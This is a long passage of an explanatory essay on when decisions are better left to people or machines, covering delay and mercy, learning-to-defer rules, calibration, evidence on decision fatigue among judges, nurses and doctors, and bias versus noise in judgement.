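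Delay also leaves room for mercy, which here means easing a consequence that the rules allow. Huq considers mercy a poor basis for a right to a human decision, because nobody is entitled to it and it has become rare even in criminal justice. But someone can have a right to ask for mercy without having a right to receive it. A prisoner with no claim to a pardon may still reasonably complain if there is nobody to ask for one.

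Cox mentions another reason to wait, from the philosopher John Rawls. It is often rational to leave the later parts of a plan vague and fill them in as they approach, because the planner will know more by then.

These benefits depend on the person affected being able to object during the delay, and on somebody being able to act on the objection. It also matters who is harmed by waiting. In *Goldberg v. Kelly* (1970), the US Supreme Court required a hearing before officials cut off someone's welfare payments. The payments continued in the meantime, so the delay protected the recipient. A new applicant waiting for a first payment gets no such protection and goes without the money for as long as the delay lasts.

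A queue is usually just harmful. Suppose, with invented figures, that a Nevada referee spends 30 hours a week on rulings and has 200 cases waiting. At three hours each, the last claimant waits 20 weeks. At five minutes each, the referee finishes them all in about 17 hours. For most of those 20 weeks nobody is thinking about the last claimant's case, so the wait does nothing to improve the decision. The three hours of work might improve it, and an agency could shorten the queue without cutting those hours by hiring more referees. In an emergency, such as when a car is about to hit a pedestrian, there is no time for three hours of work or an appeal.

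A slow procedure can also include a fast machine. A program could produce a provisional refusal in a second, and the agency could then wait 30 days for objections before making it final. The benefits of slowness are therefore a reason for pauses, appeals and someone who can be persuaded, but they don't show that people should make the first decision.

### Leaving some questions open

Cox gives a different reason for keeping some decisions with people, one that doesn't depend on their being more accurate or better at explaining themselves. In her 2025 summary, she writes that automation as people usually picture it "requires fixing in advance much of what, rationally, should be left open". She starts from the normative uncertainty of the engineer who doesn't know whether the car ought to turn. Designers of a standard machine must give it rules or an objective before it handles any cases. If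 they are unsure which objective is right, they tend to choose the most plausible one and apply it everywhere.

An automated judge can go wrong if it follows only the theory its designers think is most likely to be right. Suppose they are 51% confident in one theory of how judges should decide and 49% confident in another. In a particular case, the first theory allows a ruling for either side, while the second requires a ruling for the plaintiff. The machine might rule for the defendant, although a ruling for the plaintiff would be acceptable under both theories.

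Theories can also disagree about how serious a mistake would be. Suppose the designers are 90% confident in a theory on which ruling for the plaintiff would be a minor mistake, and 10% confident in one on which ruling for the defendant would be a huge mistake. If we assign the minor mistake an invented severity of 1 and the huge one a severity of 100, the expected severity is 0.9 × 1 = 0.9 for ruling for the plaintiff and 0.1 × 100 = 10 for ruling for the defendant. A machine that follows the favoured theory would rule for the defendant and take the larger risk.

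Cox says that rival theories may not measure mistakes on the same scale, or on any scale, so the numbers 1 and 100 may have no common meaning. This is a problem for building the calculation into the machine, as a programmer will naturally suggest, and she says that nobody, including her, has a general solution.

She therefore proposes asking how much to decide at once, which she calls scope of choice, instead of whether people or machines decide better. For example, someone can order each meal separately or commit to a diet. A standard machine forces a broad scope, because one choice of objective governs every later case. People can decide case by case, and can change how much they settle in advance. Her argument for human decisions rests on this flexibility, so it applies only where flexibility is valuable.

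She thinks a broad scope probably suits self-driving cars, since there is no time to deliberate in a crash and human drivers also rely on fixed rules, such as not swerving for squirrels. Courts may need a narrower scope, because dealing with hard cases is part of their job. She doesn't claim to know the right scope in general.

Cox's argument also differs from Meehl's example of the professor with the broken leg. The professor's hip cast changes the prediction about whether he will go to the cinema, while Cox is concerned with facts that change someone's view of what the decision should aim at. A benefits official who meets a claimant caring for a neighbour's children may begin to question the rule's definition of a family, a doubt that a more accurate forecast wouldn't raise.

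One weakness is that the argument applies to the standard kind of machine, and engineers are working on others. Cox describes research on systems that are uncertain about what people want and ask before they act. She accepts that such systems might be suitable even for courts, but only if they work in conversation with people.

The other difficulty is that Cox shows that human judges are free to weigh rival views in each case, but not that they generally do so. Many officials work from a manual that fixes the aims in advance, much as a program does. A referee with five minutes to check a finished draft is free to ask what the rule is for, but hardly has the time.

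## The case for dividing the work

Nevada could buy a program that only finds the relevant parts of the transcript and leaves the recommendation to the referee, instead of one that drafts its benefit rulings. Supporters of a middle position start from alternatives like this. They argue that a human limit, such as slowness or fatigue, justifies the cheapest remedy that deals with it well enough. Letting a machine decide is sometimes the cheapest remedy, but the limit alone doesn't show that it is.

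### Remedies that leave the decision with a person

Rest is the obvious remedy for tiredness. *Learning to Defer under Expert Drift* (Mou, Wynn and Nalisnick, 2026) cites a workshop in which 197 radiologists read mammograms. Their specificity, the share of healthy women they correctly cleared, fell from 82.74% in the early morning to 71.70% in the late morning. If tiredness caused the drop, fifteen minutes' rest in every two hours might prevent much of it, though it would take up an eighth of the reading time. We can't tell from the workshop figures how much specificity a break would restore, so a clinic would have to try it.

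A clinic can also limit how many cases each radiologist reads in a day. *Fatigue-Aware Learning to Defer via Constrained Optimisation* (Zhang, Rosewarne and colleagues, 2026) mentions a radiologist who made a critical misdiagnosis after interpreting 162 cases in a day, when 50 was typical. One mistake proves little about workload in general. But although finding a second radiologist is difficult, a cap adds little total reading time, since two radiologists reading 81 cases each spend about as long as one reading 162.

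Breaks and workload caps don't resolve disagreements between rested doctors. An independent second judgement helps, because averaging separate opinions cancels some of the noise, but it takes as much work as the first. *The Algorithmic Automation Problem* (Raghu, Blumer and colleagues, 2019) treats a second opinion as extra effort that a planner can direct to the cases where it helps most. European screening programmes instead give every mammogram a second reading.

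In structured scoring, a person rates each relevant fact separately on a written scale, and a fixed formula adds the ratings to produce a conclusion. Wittman's scale for electroshock patients worked this way. Once the scale is designed, scoring takes a few minutes per case. The method corrects uneven weighing of the facts, but a tired radiologist who overlooks a shadow will still score it as absent.

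The clinic pays for the breaks and the second reader, while the patient is harmed if a cancer is missed, so a clinic left to itself will probably set a lower standard for "well enough" than its patients would. Also, no remedy on this list lets a person decide within a second or provides radiologists where there are none. In those situations a machine has to do some of the work, and the remaining question is which part.

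### Fitts and Licklider

Air traffic control produced an early general answer. Fitts (1951), in *Human Engineering for an Effective Air-Navigation and Traffic-Control System*, worked with nine other psychologists to compare people with the machines of the day, for the American board that planned air navigation equipment. They judged people better at:

- noticing faint sights and sounds
- recognising patterns
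- improvising
- recalling relevant facts after a long time
- reasoning from examples to general rules
- exercising judgement

They judged machines better at responding fast and applying force smoothly, repeating routine tasks, storing information briefly and then erasing it, calculating and deducing, and doing many things at once.

Engineers later turned the list into a design rule that assigns each function to the human or the machine, whichever does it better. In *Why the Fitts list has persisted throughout the history of function allocation*, de Winter and Dodou (2011) defend the list as a good rough description of what designers automate in practice. They also report the objection that it rests on a "substitution myth", the idea that a machine can take over a function and leave everything else unchanged. The 1951 report had already noted one such side effect, that a pilot who relies too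 much on the autopilot may lose some skill in flying by hand.

The list has also aged. Reasoning from examples to general rules is roughly what machine learning does, and Vara sells pattern recognition. Fitts recognised in 1962 that if psychologists understood exactly how a person performs a function, engineers could presumably build a machine to do it. The human column is therefore partly a list of functions that nobody has yet explained. By then he had called the attempt at a list "trivial and somewhat misleading". Researchers still study it, though, and *Fitts' List Revisited* (Mol, Prendergast and colleagues, 2025) tested it on a physical task that a person and a robot perform together.

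A less famous proposal in the 1951 report has lasted better. The report recommended that machines monitor people, and suggested equipment that would prevent a controller from assigning two aircraft to the same block of space. The controller would still make every judgement about the traffic, and the machine would only rule out one disastrous mistake. Where people can write down in advance what must never happen, this kind of check may be the simplest remedy.

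In *Man-Computer Symbiosis* (1960), the American psychologist J. C. R. Licklider hoped for a different division of the work. People would set the goals, form the hypotheses, choose the criteria and evaluate the results, while computers did the routine work in between. People would also handle very unlikely situations, which he thought were, taken together, too common to neglect. Meehl's broken-leg case is an example.

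In 1957 Licklider logged his own working hours. He spent about 85% of his "thinking" time getting into a position to think, by finding information, plotting graphs or converting figures. He once needed several hours to put the results of six experiments into comparable form, and then a few seconds to learn what he wanted from them. He was his only subject, and he admitted that the sample was inadequate. His log does suggest that much of the slowness of human judgement comes from the work surrounding it, which a machine can do quickly without deciding anything. But that work can't always be separated from the judging. Cox's judge discovers a mistake by trying to write an opinion that "won't write".

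Licklider was willing to concede that machines alone would eventually dominate thinking. He guessed that people would first have about 15 years to use the partnership between people and computers, though he added that it might be 10 or 500.

### The deferral rule

Both schemes assign kinds of work to people or machines in advance. That doesn't help much with a pile of mammograms, where the task is always to read an image but some images are far harder than others. Raghu and colleagues argue that automation includes deciding which cases to automate, and that a program can help with this decision too. Deferral puts the idea into practice through a rule:

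- The machine settles a case when its expected loss there is below the person's expected loss plus the cost of the person's time.
- Otherwise the machine passes the case to a person.

Expected loss is how bad each possible mistake would be, multiplied by its probability. Suppose a clinic counts a missed cancer as 100 times as bad as calling a healthy woman back for more tests. If a scan has a 2% chance of showing cancer, reporting it as normal has an expected loss of 0.02 × 100 = 2, while calling the woman back has an expected loss of 0.98 × 1 = 0.98. Calling her back is therefore the better choice, although she is probably healthy. If all mistakes are equally bad, the expected loss is the probability of a mistake. *Realizable H-Consistent and Bayes-Consistent Loss Functions for Learning to Defer* (2024) similarly defines the loss from deferring as a penalty for the expert's error plus a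 fixed penalty for using the expert.

An invented example shows how dividing the work can reduce mistakes. Of 1,000 cases, 700 are easy and 300 are hard, and all mistakes are equally bad. On the easy cases the machine is wrong 1% of the time and people 2%. On the hard ones the machine is wrong 15% of the time and people 8%.

| Who decides | Errors on 700 easy cases | Errors on 300 hard cases | Total errors |
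|---|---|---|---|
| Machine decides everything | 7 | 45 | 52 |
| People decide everything | 14 | 24 | 38 |
| Machine decides easy cases, people decide hard ones | 7 | 24 | 31 |

A manager who compared only the machine's total with the people's total would reject the machine, even though it is better on 70% of the cases. The deferral rule also answers Grove and Meehl's objection to using both a formula and a clinician, because it chooses between them before either judges the case.

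The table treats people's time as free. On a hard case, a person lowers the chance of an error by 7 percentage points. If the clinic would pay £1,000 to avoid one error, consulting a person on such a case is worth up to £70. If it costs more than that, the rule assigns every case to the machine. The same would happen if engineers brought the machine's error rate on hard cases below 8%, even if people's time were free. Someone who thinks a machine's mistake is worse than a person's can give it more weight, but in this example it would have to count more than twice as much before the rule returned the easy cases to people.

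The split is better than all-human judgement only if people remain good at the hard cases. The machine makes 7 errors, so the split matches the all-human total of 38 if people make 31 errors on the 300 hard cases, a rate of about 10.3%. Above that rate, the split is worse than leaving everything to people. This comparison assumes that the split itself caused the rise in human error, perhaps because a day of nothing but hard cases is more tiring or because people get out of practice. If the hard cases had become harder for some other reason, people working alone would make more mistakes too, and the split would still have 7 fewer errors.

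Human error could also fall, because people relieved of 700 cases would have more time for the other 300, or could read them twice. If that lowered their error rate to 6%, they would make 18 errors on the hard cases and the total would be 25.

A deferral rule, which assigns each case to a person or a machine, needs an agreed measure of how bad each error is. Where people still dispute how much a predicted risk should count, as in sentencing, the outcome of a case may be easy to predict even when the right decision is hard to judge. A rule based on prediction errors would give that case to the machine.

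### Estimating who will be wrong

To apply the rule, a program needs two estimates for every case: how likely it is to be wrong itself, and how likely a person is to be wrong. Raghu and colleagues produced both for photographs of the back of the eye, which doctors use to detect diabetic retinopathy:

1. They trained a program on photographs that doctors had graded, so that it could identify patients who needed a specialist.
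2. They trained two smaller programs. One predicted whether doctors would disagree with one another about a photograph, and the other predicted whether the main program would disagree with the doctors.
3. They subtracted the machine's predicted error from the doctors' predicted error. A high score meant that the machine had the greater advantage, and the highest-scoring photographs went to the machine.
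4. They shared out the doctors' gradings among the remaining photographs, and checked all the answers against grades that several doctors had agreed on after discussion.

Doctors alone were wrong about 5.5% of the time, the machine alone about 4%, and the best split between them about 3.5%. Keeping people involved therefore helped, even though the machine was better on average. The doctors were less likely than the machine to be wrong on about 5% of the photographs, and some of the gain came from having several doctors grade the hard ones. The score also picked out a group of photographs, 44% of the total, on which the machine made no mistakes, although the test set was small and might not have revealed rare mistakes.

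Nobody worked under this arrangement. The researchers used gradings that doctors had already made, so the 3.5% is based on the assumption that doctors would do just as well if they saw only the photographs the machine passed on. The 10.3% limit in the invented example depends on the same assumption.

Other researchers train the program and its deferral rule together. *Consistent Estimators for Learning to Defer to an Expert* (Mozannar and Sontag, 2020) uses a "classifier", which predicts the answer, and a "rejector", which assigns each case to the classifier or the expert. "Defer" is treated as one more answer the program can choose. Each training case raises the score of the correct answer, and also the score of "defer" if the expert got the case right. On a new case, the program picks the option with the highest score. This training approximates the ideal rule given by Mou and colleagues,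 which, leaving aside the cost of time, is to defer whenever the person is at least as likely as the machine to be right.

Learning to defer differs from having a program withhold its answer whenever it is unsure. As *The Confidence Gate Theorem* (2026) notes, it usually includes an explicit model of the human expert's performance. A blurred photograph may be unreadable to the doctor as well as the program, and passing it on then takes time without improving the answer.

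The estimates must also be calibrated. *To Defer or Not to Defer* (2026) defines a confidence score as calibrated if predictions with confidence p are correct with probability p, so a calibrated program is right in 90% of the cases where it reports 90% confidence. Raghu and colleagues didn't use their main program's raw scores as error probabilities, because the large neural networks used for such tasks are known to be poorly calibrated.

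In the invented example, poor calibration can wipe out the whole gain. Suppose the machine reports 95% confidence on the hard cases but is right on only 85% of them. Under the rule, the machine keeps every case, because its supposed 5% error rate is lower than people's 8%. The clinic then makes 52 errors, 14 more than it would have made without the machine. If the machine instead reports only 90% confidence on the easy cases and accurate confidence on the hard ones, people get all 1,000 cases and the clinic gains nothing.

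Calibration alone isn't enough, though. A machine that reported 94.8% confidence on every case would be perfectly calibrated, since it makes 52 errors in 1,000, but nobody could use its scores to separate easy cases from hard ones. Confidence can also be accurate overall but too high for one group of patients, who would then miss the human reading they needed. *Beyond Augmented-Action Surrogates for Multi-Expert Learning-to-Defer* (2026) lists uneven errors across groups, overreliance on imperfect experts and unclear accountability among the risks of deferral.

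A program also cannot defer a case because of a fact that nobody recorded, such as the professor's hip cast. Several of the 7 errors on the easy cases may come from such facts, and no person would see those errors. For the people in those 700 cases, dividing the work replaces human judgement with machine judgement.

People's answers also become scarce once the system is running. Mou and colleagues point out that the program can learn whether the expert was right only on cases it deferred, and that this information may arrive late, contain mistakes or never arrive. A clinic could keep its estimates up to date by also sending people a random sample of the easy cases, although this would use some of the time it had saved. The screening system that Vara sells depends on such estimates staying accurate.

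### Deferring to someone who gets tired

Most deferral systems assume that the person is equally reliable all day. Mou and colleagues built one that tracks whether the person's recent answers were right and sends them fewer cases as their accuracy falls. It was more accurate overall than systems that ignored changes over time, in tests on everyday pictures, chest X-rays and hate speech. The experts in these tests were simulated, though some were modelled on the declining accuracy of real people who had labelled pictures.

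Zhang and colleagues set limits on the share of cases that a person receives. In one of their example settings, the simulated person starts at 80% accuracy, warms up to 95% and then declines towards 50% as cases accumulate. Sharing the work beat both the machine alone and the person alone. But the researchers built the decline into the simulation, so the result shows that their method can exploit such a pattern, but not how closely real people follow it. In the simulation, every case also adds the same amount of fatigue, however hard it is, and the person never recovers during the session.

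Because of that last assumption, the simulation can't compare handing cases to the machine with giving the person a break. The deferral rule also leaves out breaks. At the end of a long day it compares the machine with an exhausted radiologist, so it may give the machine cases that a rested radiologist would read better the next morning.

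## Do tired people judge worse?

Zhang and colleagues built a decline in accuracy into their simulated radiologist, and the argument for machine judgement depends on real people declining in much the same way. One proposed form of this decline is decision fatigue, a drift towards easier or default choices after many decisions. Sleep loss and lapses of attention while watching for something rare are separate problems, though a radiologist at the end of a night shift may have all three.

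### The hungry judges

The best-known evidence for decision fatigue comes from parole hearings in Israel. *Extraneous factors in judicial decisions* (Danziger, Levav and Avnaim-Pesso, 2011) analysed 1,112 rulings by eight experienced judges, whose boards handled about 40% of the country's parole requests. Each judge heard between 14 and 35 cases a day, at about six minutes each, and stopped twice to eat. The judges granted about 65% of requests at the start of each session and almost none by the end. After a meal, the share returned to about 65%.

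Danziger and colleagues suggest that repeated decisions wear judges down until they fall back on the easier one, refusing the prisoner's request. Granting a request took 7.4 minutes on average and refusing one took 5.2, and written rulings that granted requests were nearly twice as long. Of 16 board members who answered a survey, 15 thought the order of cases made no difference. But the researchers didn't measure how tired the judges were, and because every break came with food, they couldn't separate the effects of rest and eating.

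The finding soon became a standard argument for artificial intelligence in courts. *Beware the Lure of Narratives* (Chatziathanasiou, 2022) collects examples from scholarship, policy papers and opinion columns. When critics object that a program may be biased, its defenders reply that hunger leads judges to keep people in prison.

The effect is suspiciously large. The success rate fell from 65% at the start of a session to roughly 5% at the end, so the odds of success at the start were about 35 times those at the end. *The irrational hungry judge effect revisited* (Glöckner, 2016) converts this into a gap of almost two standard deviations, when psychologists usually call 0.8 large. The psychologist Daniel Lakens argued in Nautilus that no psychological mechanism could produce such a gap, and that researchers should dismiss the finding. If hunger affected people this much, he wrote in a passage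 that Chatziathanasiou quotes, society would fall into "minor chaos every day at 11:45". Few sessions ran long enough to fill the last positions on the graph, and Danziger and colleagues note that the drop is nearer 45 percentage points if the graph covers only 80% of each session's cases.

The order of the cases may explain part of the decline. Weinshall-Margel and Shapard (2011), in *Overlooked factors in the analysis of parole decisions*, interviewed people who took part in the hearings and gathered 227 further decisions. They reported that boards try to finish all the cases from one prison before a break, and that prisoners without a lawyer usually go last. Those prisoners are less likely to win, so even a judge who never tired would refuse more requests towards the end of a session. Danziger and colleagues replied that the decline remained after they accounted for whether prisoners had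 lawyers, but Glöckner points out that they didn't report whether it was as steep.

Glöckner also showed that ordinary time management could produce a similar curve with the cases in random order. He simulated a judge who makes no errors, grants 36% of requests, as the real judges did, and takes a break when the next case looks too long to fit into the session. Favourable rulings take longer, so they are less likely to fit. With five minutes left, the judge has time for 12% of the favourable cases but 46% of the unfavourable ones. Out of 100 waiting cases, about 4 favourable and 29 unfavourable ones would fit, so the judge would grant about 13% of the requests heard at that point. The case that didn't fit opens the next session, and it is more likely than usual to be favourable, which produces the jump after the break.

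This explanation works only if the judge or a clerk can guess how long the next case will take, perhaps from the thickness of the file. Danziger and colleagues maintain that judges knew nothing about upcoming cases. When Glöckner removed this foresight from his simulation, the decline disappeared. It came back, still without foresight, when he dropped the last 5% of cases from each session, as the original graph did, and made each ruling slightly resemble the one before. He showed that the pattern can arise without fatigue, but not that it did so in the actual rulings.

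Two members of the original team later helped study 804 rulings from the same parole system. *Early Release via Parole and Recidivism* (Meier, Levav and colleagues, 2025) reports a weaker decline, from about 60% to about 30%. Differences in legal representation didn't explain it, and the researchers found little support for several predictions of Glöckner's explanation. The original drop of 65 points now looks badly inflated. A decline about half as steep may be real, though the evidence comes from one country and partly from the same people. *An integrative review on unveiling the causes and effects of decision fatigue* (Choudhury and Saravanan, 2026) summarises a study of 39,157 cases in other courts, where the time of the hearing had small and inconsistent effects on bail and release.

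The theory behind the parole study has held up less well than its data. Danziger and colleagues drew on ego depletion, the idea that self-control and decision-making use up a limited mental resource. In 2016, 23 laboratories ran the same experiment on 2,142 people to test whether a demanding task would make them do worse on the next one. Glöckner reports a difference of 0.04 standard deviations, too small to distinguish from zero. Defenders can fairly reply that a short laboratory task is no substitute for a day of hard cases, but they still need good evidence from real working days.

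### Two nurse helplines

Medical helplines offer a better test than parole boards, because nobody chooses the order of the calls and the nurse judges each one within minutes. *Clinical decisions and time since rest break* (Allan, Johnston and colleagues, 2019) covers about 4,000 calls to 150 nurses in Scotland. The odds that a nurse referred the caller to another health professional the same day rose by 5.5% with each call since the nurse's last break. A same-day referral is the safest choice for the caller and the most expensive for the health service.

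The odds that a nurse would refer a caller rose by 49% on average from just after one break to just before the next. If, hypothetically, nurses referred half of their callers straight after a break, they would refer about 60% just before the next one. The time since the start of the shift made no significant difference.

Andersson, Lindberg and colleagues (2025), in *No evidence for decision fatigue using large-scale field data from healthcare*, studied nurses on a Swedish helpline. They predicted that tired nurses would rate calls as more urgent and would give their own most common rating more often, but they found no evidence of either. They registered their hypotheses and methods before they had access to the data, so they couldn't try many analyses and keep the one that showed a pattern.

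Their best comparison comes from the afternoon, when two shifts overlap and calls reach the nurses in a near-random order. By then, nurses on the morning shift had worked for 6.5 hours and taken about 26 calls, while those on the afternoon shift had worked for just over half an hour and taken about four. The researchers also compared calls shortly before a break with calls shortly after it. They collected 231,076 calls, but each of the four main tests used only 2,779 to 9,648 of them.

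They reported the results as Bayes factors. A Bayes factor measures how much more probable the data are under one hypothesis than under another, and it tells a reader how far to change their mind:

odds after seeing the data = odds before × Bayes factor

In all four tests, the data were more than 22 times as probable if fatigue had no effect as if it had the predicted effect. After one such test, someone who began with even odds should be about 96% confident that there is no effect. Someone who began by thinking an effect ten times as likely as no effect should now think no effect about twice as likely as an effect.

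The size of a Bayes factor also depends on how big an effect the rival hypothesis predicts, and the prediction behind the Swedish figures exaggerates the evidence for no effect. Urgency ratings run from 0 to 4, so two groups of nurses can't differ by more than 4 points. The researchers represented the fatigue hypothesis with a bell curve with a standard deviation of 10, which puts more than two-thirds of its weight on differences that the scale can't produce. A hypothesis that gives most of its weight to impossible results will fit the data worse than almost any rival. In the afternoon comparison, the tired nurses rated calls 0.071 points more urgent, with a standard error of 0.038. Had the fatigue hypothesis predicted differences of around 0.1 points, the same data would have favoured it by about 3 to 1.

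The range of plausible effects is a safer guide. For urgency in the afternoon comparison, it runs from about zero to a tenth of a standard deviation, half the effect the researchers had set out to detect. Around breaks, both estimates were slightly in the opposite direction from what decision fatigue would produce. If fatigue changed the Swedish nurses' ratings at all, it changed them very little.

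The results from the two helplines conflict less than the headline findings suggest. Allan and colleagues found that time since the start of the shift didn't matter, and the Swedish afternoon comparison mainly tests the same thing. Only the Swedish comparison around breaks contradicts their finding, and it covers about 75 nurses. Andersson and colleagues had no record of breaks, so they inferred them from gaps between calls. Some of those gaps may have been paperwork, which would hide a benefit of rest. They also averaged several calls on each side of a break, which would make a change that builds up call by call look smaller. The Swedish nurses also work with software that guides them through the caller's symptoms, which may keep their judgement steady when they are tired.

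The Scottish result has a weakness too. Nobody assigned breaks at random, so callers late in a run may have differed from those early in it. In the Swedish data, for example, the share of calls that nurses rated most urgent rose from 14.8% around 8 a.m. to 21.1% around midnight. Andersson and colleagues think this rise, which looks just like a fatigue effect, probably reflects who calls when, since people have fewer alternatives once their local clinic has closed.

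### Different or worse?

A nurse who refers more patients late in a run of calls may be making more mistakes, or fewer. Most research on decision fatigue records what people decided, with no way to tell whether they were right. Lending is an exception, because whether the customer repays is later evidence of whether the decision was right.

Baer and Schnall (2021), in *Quantifying the cost of decision fatigue*, examined 26,501 requests from companies that wanted easier terms on their bank loans. The bank's algorithm had already settled most of that month's requests, leaving harder ones to the 30 credit officers in the study, who each handled about 46 a day. For a typical request, the chance of approval was 36% before eleven in the morning and about 4 percentage points lower between one and two in the afternoon. Approvals had recovered by three, then fell again after five. An electronic queue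 set the order of requests, and customers' later repayments hardly varied with the hour of the decision, so riskier requests at lunchtime probably don't explain the dip.

Baer and Schnall put a price on the dip in three steps:

1. They estimated that the officers would have approved 569 more requests if they had decided all day as they did before eleven.
2. They estimated how much approval raised each customer's chance of repaying. Across the 569 requests, this came to 32 more repaid loans.
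3. They multiplied each customer's gain by the size of the loan and added up the results, which gave $509,023 for the month.

The dip in approvals changed about 2 decisions in every 100, and the six-digit cost estimate is less certain than it looks. Officers approve customers who seem likely to repay, so part of the link between approval and repayment may come from things the officers noticed and the bank didn't record. The estimate also leaves out what easier terms would have cost the bank. About 230 of the 569 customers repaid even though officers had turned them down, so concessions to them would have gained the bank nothing. The bank logged when officers made decisions but not when they took breaks, so Baer and Schnall couldn't check whether rest raised approvals again.

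Meier and colleagues also knew which prisoners later returned to prison. They estimate that each extra percentage point in the chance of parole lowered the chance of returning by 0.6 points. If that is right, refusals late in a session were bad for public safety as well as for the prisoner. But the estimate implies that parole lowers a prisoner's chance of returning by 60 points. Only about half of those who served their full terms returned, so the true benefit is probably much smaller.

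Forecasts can also be checked against results. Choudhury and Saravanan describe a study of 605,835 company earnings forecasts, which became less accurate as an analyst issued more in a day. But the analysts chose their own order and covered important firms first. They may have put less work into the minor firms, and forecasts for those firms might have been worse at any hour.

### Doctors through the working day

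Studies of health workers have mixed results. *Systematic review of the effects of decision fatigue in healthcare professionals* (Maier, Powell and colleagues, 2025) found 82 publications, and 45% of the statistical tests in them showed a significant effect. If fatigue had no effect, only about 5% should be significant by chance, so chance alone is unlikely to explain the 45%.

The evidence is also hard to trust, because few researchers say in advance what a tired decision would look like. Studies treat refusal as the easy choice for a parole judge, but prescribing as the easy choice for a doctor whose patient wants antibiotics. Andersson and colleagues complain that the direction of the effect is seldom obvious beforehand but easy to explain afterwards.

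In *Assessing Decision Fatigue in General Practitioners’ Prescribing Decisions*, Maier, Powell and colleagues (2024) predicted that family doctors in Australia would prescribe more antibiotics, opioids and benzodiazepines (a class of sedatives) as the day went on, because patients often ask for them, and fewer preventive drugs, which take more explaining. Over 262,456 visits, the odds of an antibiotic prescription rose by 8.7% for every 15 more patients a doctor saw. The odds of a statin, which lowers cholesterol, fell by 22%, and those of an osteoporosis drug fell by 25%. Contrary to the predictions, opioid prescriptions didn't change and benzodiazepine prescriptions fell slightly.

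The result for preventive drugs is large and matches the prediction, but doctors may not see the same kinds of patient in the morning and the evening. People with long-term conditions may book early appointments, while children with fevers may come later in the day. The researchers adjusted for the patient's age and several other characteristics, but not for why the patient came.

Gutman, Eskenazi Anoshi and colleagues (2026), in *Decision fatigue among military primary care physicians*, analysed about two million visits by soldiers to Israeli army doctors. Doctors gave sick leave in 12.4% of visits at eight in the morning and 8.0% at four in the afternoon, while emergency referrals rose from 2.3% to 3.0%. The researchers also examined antibiotics for colds and X-rays for back pain, because earlier work suggested that fatigue affects both, but neither followed a consistent trend. Their only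 measure of tiredness was the hour, and sick leave may have fallen because soldiers who felt too ill for duty came early.

Tiredness might also build up over days. Kruer, Boyd and colleagues (2025), in *Decision fatigue in hospital medicine*, followed 43 American hospital doctors, who typically worked seven days in a row. They found signs of poor decisions, such as prescriptions for drugs that counteract each other, no more often late in a run of days than at the start.

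Each extra patient raised the odds of at least one event that day by 10.7%. More patients bring more chances for something to go wrong, so this increase need not mean the doctors were overloaded. They typically had 13 patients, and an event occurred on 23% of days. If every patient carried the same fixed risk, a fourteenth would raise the odds by about 9% without any loss of judgement.

### Sleep loss and lapses of attention

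Sleep loss has much better evidence behind it than decision fatigue, partly because researchers can impose it at random. In 2003 Hans Van Dongen and colleagues limited volunteers to four, six or eight hours in bed a night for two weeks. On tests of attention and memory, those allowed six hours or less got steadily worse but hardly noticed it, and some ended up performing as badly as people who had gone two nights without sleep.

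Judges may be affected too, but the evidence is thinner. Meier and colleagues cite a study in which judges ruled more harshly after losing sleep to the spring clock change. The legal scholar Holger Spamann objected in 2018 that this result depended on how the researchers had selected and transformed the data.

In hospitals, the effect of removing long shifts depends on what else changes with the rota. Christopher Landrigan and colleagues reported in 2004 that junior doctors in intensive care made 36% more serious errors on a schedule with shifts of 24 hours or longer than on one without them. In 2020, a larger trial led by Landrigan in children's intensive care found more errors on the schedule without the long shifts, but the doctors on that schedule also had more patients each.

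A well-rested radiologist can still miss a cancer because the last 50 scans were normal. In laboratories, people who watch for rare signals often miss more of them as time passes, which matters to anyone whose job is to monitor a machine. CO-OPS, a randomised trial in English breast screening, tested whether this kind of lapse leads to missed cancers. If the two readers work through a batch of mammograms in the same order and both become less attentive towards the end, they are less attentive to the same women's scans.

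In a trial published in 2016, Sian Taylor-Phillips and colleagues had the two readers of each batch of mammograms work through a randomly chosen half of the batches in opposite orders, so that one would be fresh where the other was tired. Among almost 1.2 million women, the readers found cancer in 0.88% when the orders differed and in 0.87% when they matched, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The batches held only about 30 women each, so the trial can't rule out a decline over a whole day at the screen. The 197 radiologists in the workshop that Mou and colleagues cite did get worse over a morning, but they got worse at clearing healthy women, and they were reading test images instead of deciding who should come back to the clinic.

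## Does consistency make judgement more accurate?

Tiredness is only one cause of noise in human judgement. A machine that always gives the same answer to the same case removes the variation whatever its cause, but the gain in accuracy depends on how large the variation was and how far off the machine's answer is.

### Bias and noise

Suppose several loan officers estimate, in per cent, the chance that the same borrower will default. Their bias is their average error. Their noise is the standard deviation of their estimates, which measures how far a typical estimate lies from the group's average. Statisticians often score estimates by squaring every error and averaging the squares, so that large errors count for more. This score has two parts:

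mean squared error = bias² + noise²

Each officer's error is the bias plus that officer's deviation from the group's average. Squaring the sum gives the bias squared, the deviation squared and twice the product of the two. Deviations above and below the average cancel out, so the product averages zero and only the two squares remain.

In an invented example, the officers' estimates are 2 points too high on average, with noise of 6, so their mean squared error is 2² + 6² = 40. A program that overestimates every borrower by 5 points has a mean squared error of 5² + 0² = 25, so it is more accurate than a single officer although its bias is more than twice as large. If its bias grew to 7, perhaps because conditions had changed since its training, its error would be 49 and it would be less accurate than the officer.

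A program can also be perfectly consistent and unbiased on average but still inaccurate. If it scores half of all borrowers 5 points too high and the other half 5 points too low, and always gives the same borrower the same score, its average error is zero but its mean squared error is 25. A bank that uses the formula therefore has to work out the bias separately for each kind of borrower.

Removing variation from judgement can also remove skill. Goldberg's statistical copies of psychologists were more accurate than most of the psychologists they copied, but Kaufmann and Wittmann include a study in which the copies did worse. Clinicians estimated people's IQs from their responses to the Rorschach inkblot test. The clinicians' estimates correlated with measured IQ more strongly than the copies' estimates did, by 0.14 in one comparison and 0.17 in another. The clinicians were probably using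 combinations of clues that a weighted sum couldn't reproduce, though they judged only 30 profiles.

### How noisy are people?

The best-known measurement of noise comes from an insurance company and is a central example in Kahneman, Sibony and Sunstein's *Noise* (2021). According to Insurance Thought Leadership's *Our Big Problem*, the exercise took place in 2015 with 48 underwriters, the staff who set premiums. Each priced the same set of realistic cases. In an interview quoted in Conversable Economist's *Bias Has Been Overestimated at the Expense of Noise* (2019), Kahneman defines the measure as the difference between the premiums set by two randomly chosen underwriters, divided by the average of those premiums.

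Executives at the company expected a difference of about 10%. The median difference was 55% for underwriters and 43% for the adjusters who decide how much to pay on a claim, according to strategy+business' *How noisy is your company*. If two underwriters' premiums average £10,000, a 55% difference means that one asks for £7,250 and the other for £12,750, so the customer's price depends heavily on who handles the file. Judges in criminal cases vary on a similar scale. Next Big Idea Club's *Noise* describes a study in which the average sentence was seven years and two randomly chosen judges differed by 3.5 years.

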